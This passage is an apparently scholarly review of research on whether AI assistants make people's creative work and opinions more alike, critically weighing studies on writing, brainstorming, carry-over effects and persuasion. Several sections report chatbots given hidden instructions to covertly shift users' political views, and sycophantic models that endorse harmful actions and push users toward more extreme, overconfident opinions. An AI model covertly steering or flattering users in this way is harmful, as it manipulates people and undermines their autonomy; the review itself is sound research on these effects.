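A later experiment suggests that planning is especially important. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided the writing of a story into six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In some chains a different person did each step, in others a model did them all, and in the rest a person filled one role while a model filled the others. The experiment involved 333 participants and produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately.

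Stories written entirely by models got higher ratings for creativity than those written entirely by people, but they were less varied. Adding a person to a chain of models increased variety most when the person planned or revised the story. Human revision lowered the creativity ratings, while human planning kept them as high as those of the all-AI stories.

The extra variety from a human plan also remained after models carried out all the later steps. Li and colleagues found that models tended to keep what was already in a story and add detail, while people more often cut or substantially changed things. If Theo plans a story about a lighthouse keeper's tax audit, a model will probably keep the audit and add details such as a description of the lighthouse.

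This is almost the reverse of Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the stories. Together, the two experiments suggest that who decides what the story is about matters more than who writes the sentences. The evidence is limited, because Li and colleagues had only about 22 to 24 complete chains for each arrangement. They also studied stories, where the initial idea determines much of the content. The finding may not apply to scientific reports, where the idea might be fixed before anyone starts writing.

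### Two assistants instead of one

Giving each person several assistants with different roles might also preserve variety. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*. Participants wrote one argumentative essay and one creative essay, with about five minutes for each.

Some participants wrote alone. Others had one general assistant, either Claude or ChatGPT, which gave brief feedback as they wrote. The rest had both assistants at once, each assigned a different role. For an argumentative essay, one raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. For a creative essay, one focused on imagination and voice, and the other on structure and craft.

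To measure variety, Kumar and colleagues had a language model pick out three to five main points from each essay, then calculated the average similarity between different writers' points.

| Assistance | Average similarity of ideas | Difference from writing alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One general assistant | 0.748 | Statistically significant |
| Two specialized assistants | 0.737 | Not statistically significant |

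The experiment doesn't establish that two specialized assistants are better for variety than one. The relevant comparison is between 0.748 and 0.737, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time even if the two arrangements had the same effect. One result was significant and the other was not, but this doesn't mean that the two differ significantly from each other.

If the difference is real, we also don't know what produced it. The people with two assistants had both two models and specialized roles, so either might have helped. The number of models seems less likely to be the main reason, because the group with one general assistant was split between Claude and ChatGPT, and its members' ideas still converged. An experiment in which one model played both specialized roles could separate the two explanations.

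Essays improved by similar amounts with one or two assistants. But people with two were more likely to feel overwhelmed or confused, and one participant found it distracting when suggestions from both popped up. People may not keep using two assistants outside a laboratory if it makes writing unpleasant, even though it preserves variety.

Only 247 of the 419 people recruited for the experiment produced usable essays. Kumar and colleagues attribute this partly to automated programs posing as participants, a problem Schaeffer and colleagues also had when they tried to collect human metaphors. If some people in the group without AI secretly used a chatbot, their essays would be more alike, and the experiment would underestimate how much assistants reduce variety. Jo and Raghavan's participants had to stay in a full-screen window and could not paste in text from elsewhere, so secret chatbot use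 is less of a concern in their trials.

### How large the effect is

The most useful overall estimate comes from *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis that combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. The studies compared people who created something with generative AI to people who worked without it. Most were laboratory experiments, but some compared work from before and after AI tools became common.

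They found that using AI made people's work more alike. A conference paper on the same studies, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the average effect at *d* = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was statistically significant and held up when the researchers analyzed the data in other ways. They found no sign that it resulted from journals favoring positive findings.

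By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Suppose we score every text by how similar it is to the others in its group, and the scores follow a bell curve. If we pick one text written with AI and one without at random, the AI-assisted one will score higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. So it would be very hard to tell from one person's text whether AI had made it more typical.

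*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a much larger meta-analysis with 1,955 effect sizes, found that people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Relative to the normal spread between people, the loss of variety is somewhat smaller than this typical gain in performance. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on the task. An increase in similarity of a third of a standard deviation could be trivial for birthday messages but serious for proposals to prevent a pandemic.

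The effect also depends on the task. De Rooij and Biskjaer grouped the studies into idea generation, open-ended creativity tests, writing and visual art. People converged most when generating ideas for a specific problem, such as how to improve public transportation. The effect was smaller on open-ended tests, such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip.

According to Dolan, this is probably because people rely more on a model's predictable solutions when the problem is specific. Specific problems may also have fewer reasonable answers. If ten people ask how to improve the buses, a model may suggest more frequent service to most of them, and each will have good reason to accept it. People listing uses for a paperclip can more easily add unusual ideas of their own.

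The average of 0.334 therefore isn't a good prediction for every use of AI. It combines results from people who took a single idea from a model and people who had it write large parts of their text, and the available studies hardly cover music. Some of the studies also suggest that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, but few have tested this.

de Rooij and Biskjaer argue that an effect that is subtle in any one case may become important when very many people use AI. That is true, but only up to a point. Suppose that AI makes assisted texts more similar to one another but no more similar to unassisted texts. If 10% of writers use AI, both texts are AI-assisted in only 1% of pairs, so the average similarity of everyone's writing hardly changes. If 90% of writers use it, both are assisted in 81% of pairs.

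The loss of variety therefore grows much faster than the number of users. But most of these experiments already compare a group in which everyone had access to AI with a group in which nobody did, so they estimate roughly what would happen if everyone used AI once under similar conditions. Having a billion users instead of a hundred wouldn't make the average pair of texts any more alike. The effect would grow only if something changed over time, for example if people relied on assistants more heavily or began to think more like them.

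## Studies over days and weeks, and after the AI is taken away

Most single-session experiments look only at what people write with an assistant, so they can't show whether the people themselves have changed.

A single test without the assistant wouldn't be enough to show this either. Suppose Mona and Theo spend a week listing unusual uses for household objects with a chatbot's help. They then list uses for a sponge without it and produce very similar lists. The chatbot may have influenced how they think, but they may also have already thought alike, or a sponge may have few uses. A test before that week would show whether they already thought alike, and a comparison group that never had the chatbot would show how much overlap to expect for sponges.

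### A week in the laboratory

*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with all of these parts. For seven days in a row, 61 university students did two creative tasks a day. They had up to three minutes to list creative uses for an everyday object, and unlimited time to propose new features for a product such as virtual-reality glasses.

On day 1, all 61 students worked alone. From day 2 to day 6, 31 of them, chosen at random, used ChatGPT while the other 30 kept working alone. On day 7, nobody had ChatGPT. About a month later, the students listed uses for a sponge, again without ChatGPT, in what the paper calls the day-30 test.

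The researchers used Sentence-BERT, an encoder designed for comparing sentences, to measure how similar the students' answers were. They also counted how many different kinds of use each student listed, as a measure of individual diversity. The table shows both measures for the object task.

| Day | Did the ChatGPT group have ChatGPT? | Similarity, comparison group | Similarity, ChatGPT group | Kinds of use per person, comparison group | Kinds of use per person, ChatGPT group |
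|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 | 0.35 | 5.87 | 6.77 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.48 | 6.30 | 8.16 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.48 | 4.58 | 6.24 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.30 | 0.45 | 6.10 | 9.81 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.48 | 0.59 | 5.93 | 9.10 |
| 6 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.53 | 5.60 | 8.71 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 | 0.36 | 5.80 | 5.71 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 | 0.39 | 4.27 | 5.39 |

Only comparisons within a day are meaningful, because the object changed. Even in the comparison group, similarity ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

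While students had ChatGPT, their answers were on average 0.13 more similar than the comparison group's. The gap was 0.03 on day 7, so about three quarters of the convergence disappeared as soon as students lost access to ChatGPT. On day 30 the gap was 0.06. For the product task, the gap averaged 0.11 with ChatGPT and fell to 0.02 on day 7, but the day-30 test did not include that task.

Liu and colleagues write that ChatGPT made the students' work increasingly homogeneous, but their numbers don't show a steady increase. In the object task, the gap was 0.16 on day 3 and 0.15 on day 6. In the product task, it fell from 0.14 to 0.06 over the same days. Five days may be too short for an effect to build up, but there is no sign here that it had started to.

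Each student listed more kinds of use with ChatGPT than the comparison group did, and about as many or more without it. So the experiment found greater individual diversity and more similarity between people, much like the "diversity paradox" in simulations of recommenders. It did not test whether each student's ideas became easier to predict from their earlier ones.

### How much the day-30 gap can show

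The claim that using ChatGPT has a lasting effect depends mostly on the gap of 0.06 on day 30. The paper reports a p-value of 0.001 or less for this gap, which would mean that chance alone would almost never produce one this large. But the paper doesn't say which statistical test it used, and many common tests would be wrong here.

Similarity is measured between pairs of people. If the researchers compared whole lists, the 30 students in the comparison group form 435 pairs and the 31 in the ChatGPT group form 465. A test that treats these 900 pairs as independent observations will greatly overstate the certainty of its result, because the experiment included only 61 people and each appears in about 30 pairs.

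For example, suppose that ChatGPT had no lasting effect and that all pairs in both groups had a similarity of 0.39, except those involving four unusual students in the comparison group, whose lists had a similarity of only 0.15 to anyone else's. Those four students would affect 110 of the 435 pairs and lower their group's average to 0.33, producing the same gap that the researchers found.

A permutation test avoids this problem. The researchers would randomly reassign the students to the two groups and recalculate the gap, thousands of times. If random groups often differed by 0.06 or more, the original gap would be weak evidence of a real difference between the groups.

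The length of the lists is another possible explanation, because longer texts can get higher similarity scores. On day 30, former ChatGPT users listed 26% more kinds of use than the comparison group, so their lists were probably longer. They had also listed 15% more on day 1, before anyone used ChatGPT. Liu and Shu found that the size of the length effect varies even among encoders trained to compare sentences. When they lengthened the same Reddit comments from 10 words to 150, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with one such encoder but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with another.

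Liu and colleagues also counted the strings of characters that students' answers had in common. On day 30, former ChatGPT users had 61% more overlap than the comparison group. Longer lists could account for nearly all of the extra overlap if the researchers compared whole lists and did not adjust for length, because two lists that are each 26% longer contain 59% more pairs of ideas that could match.

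Length explains the day-7 result less well. On that day, the two groups listed almost the same number of kinds of use, yet former ChatGPT users still had 36% more overlap. This may be better evidence of a carry-over than the day-30 result, although the students had last used ChatGPT only one day earlier.

A third measure is less informative. The researchers placed the answers on a two-dimensional map and measured the area each group's answers covered. They report that former ChatGPT users' answers were less spread out on days 7 and 30. But in the object task, the two areas were equal on day 7 (0.22), and in the product task, the ChatGPT group's area was only half the other group's on day 1, before anybody had used ChatGPT. If the areas can differ that much by chance, the difference on day 30 (0.15 compared with 0.23) adds little evidence.

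The students were also free to use ChatGPT during the month before the last test. If those who had used it in the laboratory kept using it more than the others, the gap on day 30 could come from that later use instead of the original five days. Because the last test was part of a survey, some students may have taken it at home with ChatGPT open.

### Whether creativity returned to normal

ChatGPT improved the students' work while they had it. On day 6, for instance, raters gave the ChatGPT group a total novelty score of 39.84 for the object task and the comparison group 14.80. Liu and colleagues conclude that this advantage disappeared completely once the students no longer had ChatGPT, and that the two groups' creativity did not differ significantly on day 7 or day 30.

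The paper's table of statistical tests differs from its text in two places. In the table, former ChatGPT users' product ideas were rated more useful on day 7 (p = 0.021), and their novelty scores in the object task were higher on day 30 (p = 0.038), although the text reports no significant difference.

The day 30 results also include two different figures for the gap in novelty. One table gives average scores of 2.56 for former users and 2.40 for the comparison group, a difference of 0.16, but the table of tests gives a difference of 3.69. Most likely the first table shows the score per idea, while the second compares each student's total. Multiplying the scores per idea by the number of kinds of use gives totals of about 13.8 and 10.2, a difference close to 3.69. On this reading, former users had more ideas than the comparison group, but their ideas were hardly more novel on average.

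That is weak evidence that ChatGPT made the students more creative. The researchers ran many tests, so a few would probably look significant by chance. The ChatGPT group also scored slightly higher on most measures on day 1, and comparing each student's later scores with their own day-1 scores would have accounted for this. The experiment also doesn't show that creativity returned exactly to normal, because with about 30 people per group, it had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

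Former ChatGPT users did about as well as the comparison group, or better, on nearly every measure. This is evidence against the fear that people lose their ability to come up with ideas after relying on ChatGPT for a few days.

The results also don't favor either of the two mathematical models of what happens when people stop using a system. Thejaswi and colleagues' equations predict that the gap would shrink between day 7 and day 30, and Dean and Morgenstern's predict that it would stay the same. The gap instead doubled, from 0.03 to 0.06, but chance is a likely explanation because the differences are so small and only one object was tested each day.

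### Learning a method from the AI

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested more people, 1,100 across two experiments, but only minutes after they had used AI. In the first experiment, people listed creative uses for three objects, such as a tire or a pair of pants, with two minutes for each. They then played the video game Snake for a minute to clear their minds and listed uses for a new object without help.

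The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group never had help. The second saw seven uses for each of the first three objects, written by GPT-4o. The third instead saw seven strategies for each, which GPT-4o based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist with prompts such as combining an object with something else or taking part of it away.

Neither kind of help made people more original or gave them more ideas in the final round. In some cases their ideas became less original and less varied. Kumar and colleagues attribute the lasting homogenization to the strategies.

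One reason may be that a strategy works for any object. If GPT-4o suggests that Theo make a swing from a tire, that won't help him much with a bottle, but if it suggests combining the tire with something else, he can do the same with the bottle, and so can everyone else who saw that advice. Liu and colleagues' students may have picked up similar habits from ChatGPT without being taught any strategy. After seeing it suggest making flowerpots from a brick and a shoe, a student might try the same with a sponge.

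If this is how the effect works, it may not require AI. A teacher who gave a whole class the same checklist could also make the students' ideas more alike. The experiment had no group that got its strategies from a person, so we can't tell whether the AI's strategies made ideas more alike than a person's would have. The difference outside the laboratory might be scale, since a popular chatbot can give the same advice to millions of people, while a teacher reaches one class at a time.

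In the second experiment, people saw three words and had to find a fourth that connects them, as "cheese" connects "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They did better while they had AI help. But in the final round, without help, people who had received guidance did worse than those who had never had AI. This is evidence that guidance can interfere with later performance, but the experiment couldn't measure whether people became more alike, because each puzzle has one right answer.

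Kumar and colleagues used three rounds of AI help because earlier creativity studies, including one by Ashkinaze and colleagues, had exposed people to AI only once. Three two-minute rounds are still very little compared with months of ordinary use, and the final test came so soon afterward that it could not show whether the influence lasted even an hour.

### Essays after ChatGPT

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025), from the MIT Media Lab, is the best-known study of what people do after ChatGPT is taken away. In it, 54 people wrote essays while wearing sensors that recorded their brains' electrical activity. According to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for reflecting on one's AI use, those who wrote with ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble remembering what they had written.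 Kosmyna and colleagues call this reduced engagement "cognitive debt".

People who had used ChatGPT remained less engaged when they wrote without it in the last session, according to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026). But only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session. They may have differed from those who did not return, and in such a small group, one or two unusual people could greatly affect the result. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues argue in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2026) that the findings could be interpreted more conservatively.

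Low engagement is also different from convergence. Two people could put in little effort and still write very different essays, for example if each recounts a story from their own life. The study also compared how similar the essays were, but Liu and Shu rate this comparison as vulnerable to the problem with text length, because the essays differed in length depending on which tools people had used. The study also took its embeddings from a text-generating model instead of an encoder trained to judge similarity. Liu and Shu stress that such a rating doesn't show that a result is wrong, only that somebody needs to check the original data.

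Random assignment and a suitable encoder make such a result more reliable. Liu and Shu reanalyzed the short stories from Doshi and Hauser's study, in which writers who could get ideas from AI wrote stories 10–17% longer. After Liu and Shu adjusted for length, these writers' stories were still more alike, but the effect was smaller and just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

### How few studies test people without AI

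These experiments make up a large part of the evidence on carry-over. Dolan reports that only a small subset of the 19 studies in de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis tested people on a new task after they had used AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer call the signs of carry-over in those studies preliminary. They liken AI's influence to fixation, a well-known effect in which seeing examples limits the ideas people have later.

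If fixation is the cause, the effect might fade as people forget the examples. It might also last as long as people keep using AI, because they see new examples every day. An experiment that takes the AI away for a month can't distinguish a harmless effect that fades from one that daily use would keep renewing.

Gupta and Shabista (2026) suggest in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis* that people who let AI generate their ideas get less practice at coming up with their own, become worse at it, and then rely on AI even more. This cycle could make people more alike because they would use more of the AI's ideas, and the ideas they had without it might be more obvious ones that occur to everybody. Either effect might take more than a week to appear.

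There is no direct evidence for the hypothesis yet. Gupta and Shabista support it by comparing AI to older technologies, but the evidence they cite on those is mixed. A 1986 meta-analysis found no significant harm to students' computational skills when teachers used calculators thoughtfully. In another study, people who used GPS navigation more had steeper declines in spatial memory over three years. They chose how much to use GPS, so something else may have caused both the heavier use and the steeper decline.

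To test the hypothesis, Gupta and Shabista propose recruiting people before they start using AI for creative work and following them for two to four years, with regular tests both with and without AI. This would be much better than comparing heavy and light users at one point in time, since people who find it hard to come up with ideas may turn to AI more. But it would be difficult to do now that so many people already use language models.

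Their plan also doesn't measure whether people become more alike. It tracks how many ideas each person has, how varied and original those ideas are, and how confident the person feels. All of these could stay the same while everyone's ideas converged. With little extra work, the researchers could measure convergence from the same answers by comparing different people's lists for the same object.

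Researchers could instead ask randomly chosen regular users to give up AI for several months and compare them with people who continue. This would be easier to organize, but it could miss lasting changes, as switching off the algorithmic feed on X probably did. Someone who has learned to structure every argument the way a chatbot does might keep doing so for years. If both groups had already picked up the habit, comparing them would show no difference.

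*PAUSE* describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years, spanning the periods before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems that AI could easily solve for them, with lasting harm to their performance on supervised memory questions. Research on convergence needs unassisted tests like this, but this one measured how much students remembered, not whether they had begun to think alike.

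## Whether assistants pull opinions together

Heavy users of an assistant wrote more essays that took no side, but those essays may not reflect what they believe. To learn whether assistants bring people's opinions closer together, researchers have to ask people what they think and measure how far apart their answers are, not just the average.

Suppose people rate their support for a policy from 1 to 5, and an assistant moves everyone a fraction k of the way toward the same position, a. Someone whose opinion was x ends up at

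new x = (1 − k)x + ka

If k is 0.1 and a is 4, an opinion of 1 becomes 1.3 and an opinion of 5 becomes 4.9. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 3.6. Every other gap also shrinks by a tenth, and so does the standard deviation of the group's opinions. If the assistant exerted the same pull every month and nobody drifted back, less than half the original spread would remain after seven months.

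Persuasion can also work in other ways. The table shows what could happen to two people who start at 2 and 4, on either side of the midpoint.

| What the assistant does | Person at 2 | Person at 4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls both a tenth of the way toward 4 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Moves both up by 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Agrees with each, moving them a tenth farther from the midpoint | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
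| Argues against each, moving them a tenth closer to the midpoint | 2.1 | 3.9 | 1.8 |

The spread of opinions can also grow if an assistant persuades only some people. Suppose three people hold opinions of 1, 3 and 5, and the assistant favors 5. If it moves the undecided person from 3 to 4 and doesn't affect the other two, the standard deviation rises from 1.63 to 1.70. So even when an experiment finds that the average opinion moved toward an AI's position, people may not have become more alike.

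### Writing with a biased assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

In a survey afterward, 45% of people who wrote with the favorable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Overall, the favorable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. This left the two randomly assigned groups about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Opinions might converge if everyone used assistants with the same lean, but people who use assistants with different leans can move apart.

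*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested more topics in two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, people wrote about standardized testing in education, and GPT-3.5 suggested phrases that favored it to some of them. The opinions of people who saw these suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

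Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing without help, and their opinions shifted less, so new information doesn't fully explain the shift. People may also infer what they believe from what they have just written. But opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people who probably disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, those who accepted none would have started farther from the AI's position than average, which makes their shift more convincing.

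In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people, weeks before the writing task, for their opinions on the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People who wrote with a biased GPT-4 moved from their earlier opinions toward the AI's position, while people who wrote without it did not.

Most participants considered the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and didn't think the assistant had influenced them. The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it right afterward, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. People who don't notice an assistant's bias have little reason to resist it or to look for an assistant with a different bias.

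Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model used by many people could sway a whole population. With data from the second experiment, the researchers could also test whether people's opinions became more alike by comparing the spread of opinions before and after writing.

These experiments probably overstate the influence of an ordinary writing assistant, because the researchers deliberately made their assistants take one side. In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 86% of the complete sentences that GPT-3 suggested supported the intended view. The researchers also surveyed participants soon after the writing, so they couldn't tell whether the new opinions lasted.

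### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer experiment to test what happens when people use a biased chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with most of the features of commercial ones and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, participants got used to it by doing tasks such as planning trips and checking facts.

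The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. In one group of 1,422, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). It was to argue in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions. After eight weeks, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

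Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinions in the intended direction by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point. When the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, covert persuasion changed 1% of votes and open persuasion changed 21%.

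One reason for the difference is that the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested economic topics to discuss, which raised the share to 60% by the end of the study. Even so, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

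The covert arguments also had little effect on the people they reached. Velez and colleagues estimate that the arguments shifted these people's opinions by 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. When the chatbot raised basic income covertly, the sentences that named it typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. The estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero. This is evidence against a rapid build-up, but weaker evidence about the effect of many repetitions. By the researchers' count, the average person in the covert group had only about 1.2 conversations in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, so most people saw one or two brief remarks, or none, over the eight weeks.

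People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for such arguments received 1.87 of them on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but the effect on them was no larger. This is somewhat better evidence that a few extra remarks make little difference, but we can't infer from it what dozens or hundreds would do.

### A test in which everyone discussed the topic

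During the four weeks of familiarization, the researchers also ran a test that removed the problem of rare openings by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Hidden instructions had the chatbot argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health and give the other half a balanced account.

The one-sided chatbot shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference was 0.101. About nine weeks after the researchers removed the instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A chatbot can therefore shift people's opinions without saying that it is meant to, if they discuss the topic with it. But the effect of a single episode seems to fade within a few months.

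Both tests should reduce the fear that a company could slowly shift its users' views on one political question without their noticing. Most people rarely discuss any particular political question with a chatbot, a passing remark has little effect, and the effect fades unless something renews it. A chatbot that raised the topic more often would probably have more influence, but people would be more likely to notice. Even with these restrained instructions, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

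The basic income experiment also differed from a typical campaign because the chatbot argued against each person's own view, while a company promoting a cause would argue the same side to everyone. Success would therefore have brought people's opinions together, as in the last row of the table above. Covert persuasion moved opponents of basic income 0.057 standard deviations toward supporting it and supporters 0.022 toward opposing it, which narrowed the average gap between the two groups by about 0.08. The open conversation moved opponents by 0.22 and supporters by 0.42, which narrowed the gap by 0.64.

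### A lean that nobody planned

An assistant could also have an unintended lean that affects its answers on many topics. For example, a slight preference for personal freedom over family duty could affect its advice about careers, marriage, money and the care of elderly parents. Users would bring up these subjects themselves, so none of its answers would seem out of place.

The experiment by Velez and colleagues can't detect this kind of influence because all three groups used the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. If those models leaned toward one side on other subjects, or even on basic income, that would have affected every group, so comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

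Velez and colleagues note that steering people broadly to the left or right would change answers on many topics, giving outside auditors more chances to notice. This argument holds when a company secretly changes its assistant's instructions, since auditors could compare the new answers with the old ones. But if a model has leaned one way since its training, auditors would have no earlier answers to compare. Comparing it with competing models wouldn't reveal the lean if they share it.

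*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, by Glickman and Sharot (2024), shows how an unplanned bias can arise and then spread to people. In their main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers, and it classified groups as "more sad" 65% of the time.

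The program exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a program can learn little from the faces, it can improve its guesses by favoring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a program on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and the program answered "more sad" every time.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces and saw the program's answer after giving each of their own. They had answered "more sad" about 50% of the time before they saw any of the program's answers, and this rose to 61% in the last of six blocks of trials. The researchers counted only the answers people gave before they saw the program's response to the same faces, so the increase shows that they had learned the program's bias and weren't just copying its answers. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the program's showed no such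 change.

Their answers also became slightly easier to guess. An observer who always guessed "more sad" would have been right about half the time at first and 61% of the time by the end.

Unlike the covert arguments about basic income, this influence clearly grew with repetition. But people saw the program's answer 300 times in a row, on a question where they had no strong opinion and couldn't check who was right. Opinions about taxes or marriage are probably harder to change. The experiment also covered only one round of the feedback loop, because the researchers didn't retrain the program on the people it had biased. It is still unclear whether the bias would keep growing over many rounds, or how long it would last once people stopped seeing the program's answers.

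Glickman and Sharot got a similar result with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. White men made up 85% of the people in its pictures of financial managers. Participants were asked to pick which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose White men 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterward. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

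Learning from an AI can also make people more accurate. In another of their experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots was going to the right. After practicing with an accurate program, they made smaller errors on their own. When people's answers all get closer to the truth, they usually get closer to one another too, and that kind of convergence is desirable.

### Conversations with ordinary chatbots

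The pictures and faces had a known bias, but it's harder to say where today's chatbots would lead people's opinions. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI tends to steer users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If so, that consensus would be a common position, like *a* in the formula, and opinions should converge on it.

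*DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), is the most direct test. The researchers asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on policy proposals about taxes, welfare benefits, climate, voting rules and AI chatbots. Three quarters of them then discussed one of these topics for about ten minutes with one of six popular models, which had no instructions to persuade them. The rest talked to a chatbot about travel.

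On a scale from 0 to 10, the conversations moved people's individual answers up or down by an average of 0.94 points on the US political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. The six models had similar effects.

Yet people's opinions became more varied. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on those about chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues compared this with deliberative polls on the same 65 proposals. In these polls, a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts. The standard deviation fell by 0.13 points in the polls, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points. That gap hardly changed after the chatbot conversations.

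The evidence that chatbots increased the spread is weak, because the increase was not clearly larger than among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.07). Even if chatbots did increase the spread, they didn't necessarily push the two sides apart. People may have taken different lessons from different conversations, which would also widen the spread. For example, if opinions start with a standard deviation of 3 and the chatbot moves people up or down by amounts unrelated to their original views, with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard deviation of opinions rises to 3.1.

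Still, there was no sign of the convergence that a strong pull toward the same opinions would produce. One conversation can't rule out a slow effect over years, but if ordinary chatbots mainly made people's opinions more alike, some convergence should have appeared here.

### Assistants that agree with everyone

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may fail to bring people together because they are sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. They didn't test this explanation, but others have shown that sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. In the paper's experiments, people who had talked to a sycophantic model about a conflict were less likely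 to apologize or make amends, according to Semafor. If two people quarrel and each asks a chatbot for advice, both may come away more certain of being right.

A chatbot that gives way to every user has no fixed position to pull them toward. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people debated with chatbots that took the opposing side. The people's opinions moved only 0.12 points more than those of people who read static statements, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between person and chatbot shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7, mostly because the chatbots' stated positions moved by 1.2 points.

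An assistant's agreement can also strengthen the views people already hold. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers told some chatbots to validate each person's view and others to question it. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that questioned their views had the opposite effect.

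People preferred the agreeable chatbots and considered them unbiased, while they saw the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Given a choice, many people may therefore avoid the assistants that would bring them closer to the other side.

In *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, Hedrih (2026) explains that the third experiment compared chatbots that gave facts supporting the person's view with chatbots that only offered approval. The one-sided facts were mainly responsible for making opinions more extreme, while the approval mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A chatbot that stopped flattering its users could therefore still make their opinions more extreme if it kept choosing facts to suit them.

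*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how this could mislead even someone who reasons well. Suppose Theo is trying to find the rule behind sequences of three numbers, and he guesses that the numbers must be even and rising. An agreeable assistant offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both examples fit his guess, so he grows more confident. But the assistant chose them because they fit, and it would have offered the same ones if the real rule allowed any rising numbers, so he has learned nothing about whether his guess is right.

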